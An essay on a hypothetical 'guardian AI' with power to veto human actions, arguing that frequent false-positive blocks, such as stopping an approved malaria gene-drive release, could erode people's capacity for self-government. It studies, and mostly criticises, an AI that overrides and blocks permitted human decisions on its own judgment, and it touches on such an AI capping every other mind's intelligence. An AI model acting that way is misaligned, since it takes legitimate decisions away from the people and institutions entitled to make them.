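# Frequent protective vetoes by a guardian AI and the loss of human practice in self-government

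## Guardian AI and the objection from accumulated blocks

A guardian AI is a hypothetical superintelligence (a machine far more capable than people in nearly every field) that is aligned with human interests and has the power to stop human actions it judges catastrophically dangerous. The idea comes from writing on existential risk, the risk of events that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The argument for a guardian is that wrongly blocking a harmless action causes some delay but can be reversed later, whereas allowing an action that ends civilisation cannot. It therefore seems sensible to block many harmless actions in order to stop the rare fatal one.

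Even if the guardian means well, has more foresight than any human institution, and makes only mistakes that it can reverse, people whose decisions it keeps blocking may get out of the habit of deciding, taking risks and learning from error. After long enough, they may no longer be able to do these things, and withdrawing the guardian would not restore the ability. Many small, reversible mistakes would then have caused the kind of permanent loss the guardian was meant to prevent.

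### A nanny with an end date and a guardian without one

The best-known early version of the idea is the "AI Nanny" that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel described in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). He expected a Singularity, a runaway growth of machine intelligence with radically uncertain results, and wanted the AI Nanny to delay it and keep things under control until people understood how to bring about a good one. The AI Nanny would be only mildly superhuman, though by "mildly" he meant that it might be as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would use worldwide surveillance and control a huge force of robots, with links to robot factories, buildings and self-driving cars.

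The Nanny would have strong inhibitions against changing its own goals and against rapidly changing its own intelligence. It would help to abolish disease, involuntary death and material scarcity, and it would prevent any technology that threatened its ability to do so. Two further goals could protect human choice: a strong inhibition against actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of them beforehand, and a mandate to listen to thoughtful people who suspect that it has misread its instructions. The majority clause offers limited protection, because most decisions that a guardian might stop concern one country or a few villages, and a strong majority of humanity will rarely have a view on them.

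Goertzel rests the proposal on five premises. The first four are that nobody can practicably halt the advance of technology, that small groups can do more and more damage with less and less skill and money, that people are losing the capacity to monitor what others build, and that a Nanny is much easier to make than an AI that would reliably launch a good Singularity. The fifth, which he marks as a value judgement, is that a permanent or very long constraint on new technology is undesirable. A nanny, he writes, "watches over children while they grow up, and then goes away," and he accordingly plans for the AI Nanny to end within 200 years, a figure he admits is somewhat arbitrary.

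The metaphor fits the design badly in one respect, because when its term ends, the Nanny hands control of the world to a more intelligent AI, not to the grown-up children. If the hard problems are still unsolved by then, Goertzel suggests launching the Nanny again for another couple of hundred years. It is also doubtful that people would grow up under the Nanny, since children learn to manage largely by managing. If two centuries of protection leave people worse at running their affairs, the case for another term will look stronger. Goertzel acknowledges the risks, but he replies only "Oops" to the worry that someone might spot a fatal flaw just after launch, when it is too late to undo it.

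His journal article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) leaves open whether the Nanny would delay the Singularity until people understand it better or forestall it "eternally".

A 2024 version called "Guardian AI" would make the guardian permanent, with no planned handover. It starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that beyond some level of technology civilisation is almost certain to destroy itself unless it takes unprecedented precautions. Trial and error cannot handle a risk that allows only one error, so someone has to remove every such risk in advance. On this view, human institutions cannot do this, because they would have to foresee every dangerous technology, build the defences first, watch the whole world in real time and overpower anyone who posed a threat. The proposal is therefore for an international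 body with authority above all states to appoint the first aligned superintelligence as guardian. To keep its position, the guardian would hold every other mind, including human minds, below a fixed ceiling of intelligence, though defenders add that this ceiling would be astronomically high.

A loss of human ability would defeat the Nanny plan, which needs people to have matured by the time it ends. A defender of a permanent guardian could question whether anyone would need that ability again. The objector would then have to argue either that running one's own affairs is valuable in itself or that the guardian might one day fail.

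### A mosquito release that never happens

One example is the gene drive, a technique for pushing a genetic change through a wild population. An animal normally passes a genetic change to about half of its offspring, but a gene drive raises that share to nearly all. News Ghana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations* reports that researchers suppressed malaria mosquitoes in large laboratory cages over a year, using a drive that leaves females unable to produce eggs. According to UA.News' *African countries seek control over gene drive decisions*, nobody has yet released gene-drive mosquitoes into the wild, and the researchers hope for field trials by 2030.

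Suppose a health ministry, a biosafety agency and the villages near the site argue about a release for three years and then approve it. The guardian estimates a one in a hundred thousand chance of ecological catastrophe from a change that spreads by itself, crosses borders and would be very hard to reverse, so it stops the release. Suppose also that the release would have done no harm, though nobody in the story can know this. This is plausible, since News Ghana cites environmental studies which suggest that the target mosquitoes are not keystone species, the ones on which a food web depends.

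The guardian's *veto* is its standing power to stop a human decision from taking effect, and a *block* is one use of the veto. A *false-positive block* stops an action that would not have caused a catastrophe. Stopping the mosquito release is an example. It would still be one if the release would have failed, embarrassed the ministry, or upset the local ecology for a few years, which are the kinds of outcomes people learn most from.

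The block is reversible in that the mosquitoes are still in their cages and the guardian can lift it next year. But delaying a working remedy would lead to some deaths, which are permanent. UA.News gives the World Health Organization's figure of 610,000 malaria deaths worldwide in 2024. A careful guardian can include the deaths from a delay in its estimate for this one block, so *per-decision reasoning*, which judges each block by its own expected benefit and harm, separately from all other blocks, can account for them.

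It has more trouble with what the block does to the ministry, the agency and the villages. *Self-governance* means people deciding their own affairs, singly or together, and answering for the results. *Practice* means repeatedly deciding, acting, seeing the result and correcting course, which maintains people's ability to govern themselves. In the example, they make a decision, but the guardian stops them from carrying it out. The ecologists never find out whether their forecasts were accurate, the villagers never learn whether the terms they negotiated would have held once the insects were released, and no official has to answer for anything.

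In Burkina Faso, human authorities halted a real malaria project in 2025. Target Malaria, the non-profit consortium behind the cage research, had asked to release modified mosquitoes without a gene drive. It says that two national agencies responded favourably in July, a research ethics committee approved, and the villages agreed. *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria* (Kupferschmidt, 2025) reports that the team released about 16,000 males on 11 August. A week later the facilities were sealed. APA News' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project* quotes the research ministry's announcement that it had halted all the project's activities, and reports plans to destroy the remaining samples. The government later terminated the project, citing biosafety risks, limited impact and scientific sovereignty.

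It is hard to say whether that halt was a false positive, partly because halting an activity also stops people from gathering evidence about it. More important, the halt was an exercise of self-governance, for good or ill, and a guardian's block would not be. A Burkinabè coalition had campaigned against the release and its side prevailed, the researchers can argue back, and a later government could decide otherwise. A guardian's block would take the decision away from both the campaigners and the researchers.

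### The argument in four premises

With these terms the objection takes the following form.

1. A guardian that protects against catastrophe will make false-positive blocks frequently.
2. Each of these blocks removes an occasion for practice from the people whose decision it stops.
3. The losses compound: a block does more damage to self-governance when many others have gone before it.
4. Past some point the loss is irreversible, meaning that lifting the vetoes would not repair it at any acceptable cost or within any relevant time.

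Therefore per-decision reasoning puts the cost of a block too low.

Even a careful superintelligence would make many false-positive blocks if it rated a catastrophe as so much worse than a block that it acted on very small probabilities, as the guardian did with the mosquitoes. The premise that such blocks are frequent would fail if the guardian's foresight were so good that hardly any harmless action looked even slightly dangerous to it. Whether blocks count as frequent also depends on how many decisions they are spread over. A thousand blocks a year would barely affect anyone's practice if they were scattered over billions of human decisions, but they might affect most of what parliaments, health ministries and large research programmes do if they were concentrated on those bodies.

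The second premise concerns lost occasions for practice, and losing one occasion matters little. Someone who misses one driving lesson still learns to drive. Justified blocks also remove occasions, but those would have ended in disaster, so few people will regret losing them. The objector needs the third premise to show that lost occasions lead to a lost ability, and I expect most of the dispute to be about that premise.

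If the total loss were just the sum of the losses from individual blocks, the guardian could count a small, fixed loss of practice against every block, and judging each decision separately would give the right answers.

The guardian's defenders rely on a contrast between the reversible harm of a block and the irreversible harm it is meant to prevent. The fourth premise challenges this contrast, because if enough blocks together cause an irreversible loss, both blocking and allowing actions can do permanent harm. The argument shows only that the estimate of the harm from blocking is too low, not by how much. Some dangers may be so grave that a guardian with a corrected estimate would block exactly the same actions.

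No canonical paper sets out this whole argument. Its parts come from political philosophy, law, economics and writing on AI, mostly from people working on other problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, has written about help that weakens those who receive it. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* comes close to the later premises, though it does not involve a veto. It argues that AI systems that do what people intend, and seek no power for themselves, can still wear down the human capacity to control the world, because that capacity does not preserve itself. In *Living with artificial intelligence*, the philosophers Price and Vold describe a "destination problem", in which people who succeed in building morally reliable machine gatekeepers may give up their autonomy to them, perhaps without noticing the limits placed on them. *Positive Alignment* (2026) still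 counted paternalism and legitimate authority among the "underexplored" challenges for AI that aims at human flourishing.

### Neighbouring objections

Much of the worry about powerful AI is that it will have the wrong goals or come to misinterpret the right ones. Goertzel concedes that he has no perfect solution to this problem. The objection from accumulated blocks sets it aside by assuming a guardian that aims at what is good for people. A defender may reply that a truly aligned guardian would notice the damage to people's practice in self-government and hold back. This is a serious reply, and it depends on whether the guardian could measure that damage.

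Other critics hold that being ruled is wrong even if the ruler never intervenes. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that a superintelligence with the power to interfere at will makes people unfree however kind it is, much as the pets of kind owners are still pets. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, questions whether such domination would be so bad. Their dispute does not depend on how often the guardian acts. If it used its veto once a century, Sparrow's complaint would still apply in full, but citizens would lose almost no practice in self-government. They would lose that practice if a human agency blocked their decisions every week, even if they could challenge and overthrow the agency, which would largely answer Sparrow's complaint.

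People may also give their decisions away. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) imagines "happy slaves" who let an AI choose their dinner, their job and their vote because deciding is tiring. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) warns of a subtler danger, that AI systems will nudge people's choices on such a scale that they inhibit the decentralised learning on which human truth-seeking depends. In both cases people lose practice without any veto. The ministry and the villages in the mosquito example were neither tired of deciding nor steered. They had decided to act and were vetoed, so advice to resist convenience would not help them.

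The difference affects what to measure. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux describes a mathematical model of groups in which AIs join human decision-makers, and suggests tracking how often humans override an AI's recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the AI's authority is. For a guardian AI, the first measure would have to be how often the AI overrides the humans.

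## Why each single block looks cheap

Defenders of a guardian AI have a strong argument for letting it repeatedly stop harmless actions, and that argument begins with how people learn to deal with danger.

### Risks that allow no second attempt

Most of what people know about handling danger comes from disasters that some of them survived. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom lists dangerous animals, poisonous foods, epidemics and world wars, which happened often enough for people to work out responses by trial and error. An existential catastrophe would happen only once. "There is no opportunity to learn from errors," Bostrom writes, so people must foresee new threats, act against them early and accept the moral and economic sacrifices this requires. He adds that ordinary fear is a poor guide to disasters nobody has seen, that respect for national sovereignty does not excuse inaction,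 and that the harm is greater if future generations count.

Bostrom also holds that a risk can be real for the purposes of a decision even if the feared event was never possible, because people can only act on their best estimate at the time. Before the first atomic explosion, some physicists worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. That was impossible, but Bostrom still calls the test an existential risk. So a false-positive block can still have been a reasonable decision, just as it can be reasonable to insure a house that never burns down.

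In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom argues that precautions may have to be drastic. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey, but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. The hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball. To survive drawing it, the world would have to leave the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from acting, the world cannot reliably solve its gravest coordination problems, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade.

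Bostrom's main illustration is a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Threats of punishment would not deter everybody, so the authorities would have to catch each attacker before the attack. He suggests that once a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. Each arrest would be meant to save a city, not the whole of civilisation.

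However, the hypothesis gives a guardian's defenders less support than they need. Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false, and he leaves open whether the gains from much stronger policing and global governance would outweigh the dangers. The policing he describes would suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, but hardly anyone condemns a health ministry for releasing mosquitoes against malaria. That case is closer to what he calls a Type-0 vulnerability, in which responsible people go ahead with a technology after ordinary scrutiny and a hidden risk destroys them. To protect against hidden risks, a guardian has to stop people even when nobody else sees a reason to.

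### The threshold for a block

The guardian can decide such cases with a simple rule. Let *p* be the probability that an action is catastrophic, *L* the loss if it is, and *c* the cost of blocking it if it is harmless. Allowing the action carries an expected loss of *pL*. Blocking it carries an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*, on the assumption that blocking a truly catastrophic action costs nothing worth counting. The guardian should therefore block when

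*pL* > (1 − *p*)*c*

Rearranged, this becomes *p*(*L* + *c*) > *c*, so the guardian should block whenever *p* is above the threshold

*p*\* = *c* / (*c* + *L*)

If *L* is a million times *c*, the threshold is about one in a million. If the guardian put an infinite value on survival, the threshold would be zero and the guardian would have to block everything it had the slightest doubt about, so its defenders need *L* to be finite.

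This rule applies a general principle for computer systems that sort cases into classes. Elkan (2001) states it in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*: choose the class with the lowest expected cost, given the probabilities. The textbook chapter *Cost-Sensitive Learning* gives the same threshold formula, with an example in which missing a case is nine times as costly as a false alarm. The system should then raise the alarm at any probability above 10 per cent.

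American judges make a similar comparison when someone asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that usually stops the other side from doing something until the trial. Posner (1986) wrote the comparison as a formula in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*. The judge should grant the order only if the harm from wrongly refusing it, multiplied by the probability that refusing is a mistake, exceeds the harm from wrongly granting it, multiplied by the probability that granting is a mistake. Posner said that his formula only condensed what courts already did. With an injunction, the court later decides at trial who was in the right, but no later event shows whether a guardian was right to block an action, because nobody carries the action out.

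At least one person is said to have applied a threshold close to one in a million. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* recounts a 1959 article in which the writer Pearl S. Buck described a conversation with Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project. According to Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of vaporising the Earth had exceeded roughly three in a million, and it was slightly lower. In the formula, that limit makes losing the Earth about 333,000 times as bad as giving up the bomb. Compton saw giving up the bomb as a serious loss, since he said it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take the chance.

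The story is weak evidence for the exact number. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives it as one in three million, which is nine times stricter. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, denied that there had ever been such a probability: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." If Bethe was right and the estimate had come out at four in a million, Compton would have been right by his own rule to stop the test, even though the danger did not exist.

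### A hundred thousand blocks

Suppose a guardian with a threshold of one in a million faces 100,000 actions, each with the same risk as the mosquito release, one in 100,000. That risk is ten times the threshold, so the guardian blocks them all. On average, one would have been catastrophic and 99,999 harmless. The blocks prevent an expected loss of 1,000,000*c* from the one catastrophe and cause an expected loss of 99,999*c* from the mistaken blocks. The guardian has done about ten times as much good as harm, although 99.999 per cent of its blocks were false positives.

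These false positives come from the guardian's threshold for blocking, not from bad forecasting. The guardian in the example is perfectly calibrated, so in the long run exactly one in 100,000 of the actions it rates at that risk would prove catastrophic. For actions at the threshold, it blocks *L*/*c* harmless ones for each catastrophe it prevents, which is a million in this example.

The guardian's record might look very strange to the people under it. At a thousand blocks a year, the 100,000 blocks would take a century. If the risks are independent, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of the blocked actions was dangerous and the whole century of intervention prevented nothing. Nobody could tell that century from one in which the guardian saved the world. Complaints that the guardian has never been shown to be right would therefore do little to weaken the case for blocking, but the guardian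 could not cite its record in reply.

The calculation depends on accurate risk estimates. *Cost-Sensitive Learning* warns that applying such a threshold to scores that are not true probabilities produces decisions that are called optimal but are not. If the guardian overestimates the risk tenfold and the true figure is one in a million, the 100,000 blocks avoid an expected loss of 100,000*c*, which is about equal to the harm they do. With a larger overestimate, they do net harm. To learn from results whether a risk was one in 100,000 or one in a million, the guardian would have to allow several hundred thousand such actions and count the catastrophes. Bostrom's reason for rejecting trial and error also rules out this most direct check on the guardian's estimates. The guardian would have to rely on theory, simulation and small contained experiments, and its human subjects would have to trust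 that these were good enough.

The total of 99,999*c* also assumes that the last block does no more harm than the first, which would be false if earlier blocks made later ones more harmful.

### Later, compensated or replaced

The threshold is so low partly because *L* is enormous and partly because *c* looks small. The defenders think *c* is small because people can usually get back what a block takes from them. The guardian can lift the block on the mosquitoes later, and it can also pay the villages for the wait or supply bed nets in the meantime. A superintelligence might even cure malaria by a safer method, in which case few or no people would die because of the block, although the ministry would have played no part in the cure. Posner's formula similarly counts only the *irreparable* harm that a mistaken injunction does while in force, leaving out whatever the court can put right afterwards.

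Missed deadlines are an obvious difficulty. Permission to hold a rally is worth little after the election, and a treatment cannot help a patient who has already died. In Posner's case a small maker of surgical staplers, Hospital Products, had tried to drop its American distributor, and the injunction kept the arrangement in place until trial. The distributor had posted a $5 million bond to pay for any damage if the order proved mistaken. Two months after the order, Hospital Products filed for bankruptcy. Posner was sceptical that the injunction had caused this, but he recognised that money from the bond might come too late to save the company.

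Some deadlines exist only because of rivals, and a guardian could remove those. Bostrom imagines that the atomic bomb's designers had found a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed another ten years of study to settle the question. They would have wanted to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would build the bomb first. A guardian could have stopped both sides, so neither would have lost the race by waiting. This is an advantage over human caution, though stopping rivals doesn't remove deadlines set by disease, weather or old age.

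Lost opportunities are harder to estimate, because people often discover what an action makes possible only by carrying it out. An essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies criticizes Bostrom for treating risk as a threat and neglecting the prospects that radical change might open up. It also argues that a disaster that kills a large part of humanity is much more likely than one that kills everybody. Both points would raise the threshold, by making *c* larger or *L* smaller. But the guardian would allow an action with a risk of one in 100,000 only if the lost opportunity were worth about a hundred-thousandth of everything a catastrophe would destroy. Very few single actions are worth that much, although nobody could have said in advance which early experiments with electricity would be. Bostrom himself thinks that a complete halt to technological development would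 itself be an existential catastrophe.

A guardian can quantify the harm that a delay does to third parties and, as Posner does, add it to whichever side of the comparison it belongs on. Suppose that a catastrophe would kill all of the roughly eight billion people alive. A risk of one in 100,000 is then an expected loss of 80,000 lives, and the guardian should allow the mosquito release if delaying it would lead to more deaths than that. Malaria kills 610,000 people a year, so a year's delay is enough to reverse the decision if the remedy would have prevented one in seven of those deaths. If the catastrophe would only just meet Bostrom's definition of devastation, killing 15 per cent of humanity, the threshold would fall to 12,000 deaths, or about one malaria death in fifty.

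Counting future generations favours delay again. If the people who would otherwise live in the future outnumber those alive today by a thousand to one, and count equally, the delay would have to cause some 80 million deaths to outweigh its benefit. That is about 130 years of malaria deaths at the 2024 rate. Much of the disagreement over whether a block does little harm is about how much these possible people count. Bostrom concedes that someone who cares mainly about people already alive may judge delay differently. His "bleeding world" hypothesis is that existing people are constantly dying, of ageing among other things, and every delay to a technology that could save them lets more of them die.

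The defenders' appeal to reversibility also depends on how long a block lasts. Letting the ministry act next year limits the harm of blocking it now, but if nothing has changed by then, the risk will be the same and the guardian will only have postponed the danger. To count the catastrophe as avoided, the guardian has to keep the block in place until someone resolves the uncertainty or builds a defence, so the block does little harm only if that happens soon. Sometimes it will, and Bostrom notes that even a month's delay could matter if a technology is dangerous only until defences are ready. But in a footnote to his example of the bomb and the ten years of study, he asks why the designers should not wait for ever if they should wait ten years.

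Whether a block is justified can depend on how long it lasts. Suppose that *c* is the harm done by one year's delay and *L* is still a million times *c*. A ten-year block does 10*c* of harm, which raises the threshold to about one in 100,000, the same as the estimated risk of the mosquito release. If the guardian expects to need eleven years to settle the question, it should allow the release now. It has to count the whole expected delay from the start, because if it reviewed the case each year and counted only the next year's harm, it would renew the block indefinitely. Per-decision reasoning can handle long delays, as it can deaths, but only if *c* includes all the harm the block will do before it ends. With these corrections, some blocks turn out to do substantial harm, but most blocks on actions with no urgent purpose still do little.

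### What better forecasts would change

A superintelligence should forecast much better than people do, and its defenders might expect false positives to become rarer as its forecasts improve. Perfect foresight would eliminate them, since the guardian would give every action a probability of causing harm of either zero or one. With imperfect foresight, the reduction depends on what kind of mistake the guardian learns to avoid.

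Suppose it develops a new check and applies it to the same 100,000 actions. The table gives the average results for different versions of the check.

| Check applied to 100,000 actions | Actions blocked | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 100,000 | 99,999 |
| Clears 99% of harmless actions, misses 1 in 10 dangerous ones | 100,000 | 99,999 |
| Clears 99% of harmless actions, misses no dangerous ones | about 1,001 | about 1,000 |
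| Clears 99.99% of harmless actions, misses no dangerous ones | about 11 | about 10 |

The check that misses one dangerous action in ten does not reduce the number of blocks. An action that passes it still has a risk of slightly more than one in a million, so the guardian goes on blocking everything. A check that misses nothing cuts the number of blocks by 99 per cent, but 999 of every 1,000 remaining blocks are mistakes. Even with the best check in the table, about ten blocks in eleven are mistakes.

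The guardian must also allow for mistakes in its own analysis. Before the Castle Bravo test in 1954, American scientists calculated that the thermonuclear bomb would explode with a force of about 6 megatons, and at most 8. They had assumed that only one of the bomb's two main forms of lithium would contribute to the reaction, but the other contributed even more. The explosion reached 15 megatons, and its fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom remarks that people were lucky the error was in this calculation and not in the one about igniting the atmosphere. He makes the same point about physics experiments that experts consider safe: a hidden flaw in the safety analysis is far more likely than the disaster is according to that analysis.

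Even a small doubt of that kind can push an action over a threshold of one in a million. Suppose the guardian's analysis clears an action completely, but the analysis has a one in 10,000 chance of being seriously flawed, and one in fifty actions cleared by a flawed analysis would be catastrophic. The remaining risk is two in a million, which is above the threshold, so the guardian blocks the action. The guardian could reduce its doubt by checking the result with several independent methods. The doubt may shrink to almost nothing for familiar activities, such as building another ordinary bridge. It will shrink least for actions unlike anything people have done before, such as the first release of a new organism or the first test of a new technology.

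## When small costs add up to more than their sum

Suppose a guardian AI judges each block accurately, so that every block does more good than harm. Suppose also that no block changes the effect of another, so their harms and benefits simply add. The blocks then do more good than harm in total, however many there are, so anyone who objects to the total has to object to at least one of the blocks.

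The blocks can therefore do more harm than good overall only if the guardian misjudges the harm from some of them. The most likely reason is that a block does more harm after many others, but the guardian judges each one as if it were the first. If the guardian blocks only the mosquito release, the health ministry still decides about vaccines, hospitals and new drugs, and its officials learn from the results. If the guardian has already blocked most of those decisions, the release may have been the officials' only chance in years to learn from a large decision.

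### A thousand blocks at a rising cost

The following figures are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose that *n* blocks cost *kn*² in all, where *k* is the cost of the first block, and that each block avoids 100*k* in expected losses. The *n*th block raises the total cost from *k*(*n* − 1)² to *kn*², so it costs *k*(2*n* − 1).

| Blocks made | Total benefit | Total cost | Net result | Cost of the last block |
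|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100*k* | *k* | +99*k* | *k* |
| 50 | 5,000*k* | 2,500*k* | +2,500*k* | 99*k* |
| 75 | 7,500*k* | 5,625*k* | +1,875*k* | 149*k* |
| 100 | 10,000*k* | 10,000*k* | 0 | 199*k* |
| 1,000 | 100,000*k* | 1,000,000*k* | −900,000*k* | 1,999*k* |

A guardian that assumes every block does as little harm as the first makes all 1,000. It expects a net gain of 99,000*k* but causes a net loss of 900,000*k*. A guardian that counts the harm of each block correctly stops at 50, with a net gain of 2,500*k*, because the 51st would do 101*k* of harm for a benefit of 100*k*. Using the average harm per block would also mislead the guardian. After 75 blocks the average is only 75*k*, well below the benefit, but each of the last 25 blocks did more harm than good. A critic who considered only two options, 1,000 blocks or none, would choose none and give up the 2,500*k* gain.

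Even the careful guardian can do badly if it ignores later dangers. Suppose that after the first 50 dangerous actions it meets 150 more, and blocking each of these is worth 300*k*. If it has already made 50 blocks, it can block only 100 of the new actions before the cost of the next block exceeds 300*k*, and its total net gain is 12,500*k*. If it had allowed the first 50 actions, it could have blocked all 150 later ones for a total net gain of 22,500*k*. The full cost of a block includes what it adds to the cost of later blocks.

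The benefits of blocking actions can also interact, which strengthens the case for the guardian. Civilisation can end only once, so stopping one fatal action achieves nothing if another gets through. Suppose the guardian blocked only one of the 100,000 actions in the earlier example. Civilisation would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving the rest, so that block would be worth 37 per cent of what it would be worth if the guardian blocked all the others too. The benefit of each block therefore rises by a factor of about 2.7 over the whole series, while in the illustration the harm from each block rises by a factor of 99 in the first 50 blocks.

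But the total cost may not rise so steeply. If it were *kn*¹·¹ instead of *kn*², the total for 1,000 blocks would be about 2,000*k*, and a guardian that ignored the interaction would still gain about 98,000*k*. So the objector has to show that blocks make one another worse by enough to cancel a large gain. That would take either a steep rise like the one in the table or a tipping point in people's practice, where one more block does far more damage than the one before.

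### The railway nobody voted to close

In the 1950s a passenger railway was the only reliable way to reach Ithaca, New York, in all weathers. It was slow and uncomfortable, so people drove, flew or took the bus when they could, and in May 1959 the line closed for lack of revenue. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) reports that the closure dismayed commuters, even though their own choices had caused it.

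In *The tyranny of small decisions*, the economist Alfred Kahn (1966) used the case to explain how markets can go wrong. He pointed out that each traveller decided about one journey, while the railway had to decide whether to run trains at all. If a hundred customers each choose *x*, and the market turns their choices into one large decision *X*, the same hundred people would not necessarily have voted for *X*. Every traveller may have been right about every journey, but when they drove on a fine day, they paid nothing towards having a train on a snowy one.

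A sceptic can reply that people often regret losing things they were unwilling to pay for. The commuters might have refused an annual fee to keep the line open, in which case the market did roughly what they wanted. Their dismay at losing the line does not show that they would have paid.

Unlike the commuters, a guardian issues every veto itself and can add up their effects. According to Living Economics, a teaching site, the remedy is to offer people the whole choice in one bundle, which only a government can do, but governments often lack the foresight. A superintelligence should have enough foresight to do this.

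Yet having one authority in charge is not enough. Odum (1982), in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, applied Kahn's idea to land and water. Almost half the marshland along the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared between 1950 and 1970, through hundreds of small conversions. In Florida, people added drainage canals, roads, retirement villages and wells one at a time, until the Everglades suffered worse droughts and fires. Odum could not see how anyone would reverse the damage. He thought the public would probably have voted to keep the marshes, though he cited no poll. He wanted higher authorities to consider whole regions, but he noticed that planners and politicians also find it easier to decide about a single tract of land. He blamed political pressure and narrow training. Neither need affect a guardian AI, but it would still make the planners'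 mistake if it considered each veto separately.

Isaac Asimov's novel *The End of Eternity* (1955) imagines planners with far more foresight than Odum's. They belong to Eternity, an organisation outside ordinary time that changes history in small steps to reduce human suffering. They analyse each change carefully and accept that some technology and art will be lost. Then a woman from the far future, whose people can compare many possible histories, explains the combined effect of the changes. In every history that contains Eternity, humans put safety first and reach the stars only after other species have spread there. Humanity then becomes depressed and gradually dies out. The planners could predict what each change would do to the future they saw, but they could not compare that future with one in which nobody had made such changes. Asimov invented this outcome, so the novel is not evidence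 that cautious civilisations decline.

### The self-torturer

Asimov's planners lacked information that would have changed their minds. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who has all the information he needs and can still end up in a terrible situation.

*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes a man who wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. According to Philosophy, et cetera's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2011), the device has 1,001 settings, from 0 to 1,000. He cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next, but some of the settings are excruciating. Once a week he can try them all, then he must return to his current setting and decide whether to go up by one. He gets $10,000 for each step, according to The Varsity's *What's a self-torturer to do?* (2009). He can never go back down. Every week the money seems worth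 taking, since he will not feel the difference. After 1,000 steps he has $10 million and is in such pain that he would gladly return it all to be back at 0.

The self-torturer's preferences are not transitive. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) explains that he may prefer setting 51 to setting 4, and setting 103 to setting 51, because of the money, without preferring 103 to 4. Quinn considered this predicament ordinary, observing that one more bite of food gives pleasure and will not make anyone look fatter, but very many bites will.

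The puzzle is a greater threat to the guardian than Kahn's railway, because it involves only one decider, who can compare every possible outcome in advance. Quinn answers that the man should choose an acceptable stopping point and keep to it. *The Real Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* explains that the usual theory of practical rationality forbids this, because it does not allow people to pass up something they would prefer, all things considered, and the man at his stopping point would still prefer to be one setting higher. Philosophers disagree about how to resolve this conflict. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, accepts that each step satisfies the man's preferences better than staying put, but argues that at some point he ought not to take the next one. Among other approaches, White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, considers when it is rational to revise an earlier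 intention, such as the intention to stop.

The guardian's defenders have a simpler reply, which is that the man gets into trouble because he has no consistent ranking of the settings. A guardian that gives every outcome a number has such a ranking, and if its numbers are accurate, a series of gains cannot add up to a loss. It would count each extra bit of pain as a small harm, whether or not he felt it, and stop when that harm outweighed the $10,000.

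This works only if the guardian's numbers include losses too small to detect. Suppose each block reduces an agency's ability to govern by 0.1 per cent, and the guardian's tests cannot detect a change of less than 2 per cent. The guardian would record no damage from any single block, but after 1,000 blocks the agency would have about 37 per cent of its ability left. If the guardian instead compared the agency with its condition before the first block, it would detect the loss after 21 blocks, when the total would exceed 2 per cent.

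The guardian might also get its numbers by asking people, each time, whether they would accept one more barely noticeable block in return for a little more safety. They might agree a thousand times and be horrified by the result. A guardian that treated each answer as final would then have the self-torturer's problem without sharing his psychology, because it would have adopted the same pattern of preferences from the people it was trying to serve.

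Quinn's advice to stop at a chosen point is also harder for a guardian to follow than for the self-torturer. The self-torturer gives up $10,000 by stopping. A guardian that kept to a fixed limit on vetoes might have to allow an action whose risk was well above its threshold for blocking.

### Drops of water and turns of a switch

*Self torture and group beneficence* (1997) sets Quinn's puzzle beside better-known ones about acts that do very small or imperceptible harm or good to each of many people. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a thousand wounded men in terrible thirst in the desert, and a thousand helpers who each have a pint of water. The helpers can pour their pints into a cart that will carry the water to the men, who will share it equally. Each pint gives each man a thousandth of a pint, too little for him to notice once he has a tenth of a pint. A full pint would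 do far more for the men's thirst than a tenth of one, so the other helpers still have a reason to pour after the first hundred have done so. They would have no reason to if imperceptible benefits counted for nothing.

Parfit traces the problem to two plausible assumptions. One is that pain cannot get better or worse by an amount nobody could notice. The other is that "at least as bad as" is transitive, so if pain B is at least as bad as pain A, and C is at least as bad as B, then C is at least as bad as A. If pints are added one at a time, the men notice no change between 100 pints and 101, so their pain is at least as bad with 101 as with 100. The same holds for 102 and 101. Continuing to 1,000 gives the absurd result that a full pint each relieves their thirst no better than a tenth of a pint each.

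Parfit gives up the first assumption because he thinks a man can mind his pain slightly less without noticing the difference. Someone who keeps the first assumption has to give up the second and accept that an act can be wrong because of its combined effect with other acts, even if it makes nobody's pain worse by itself. On both views, it is a mistake to ignore an effect because nobody can notice it.

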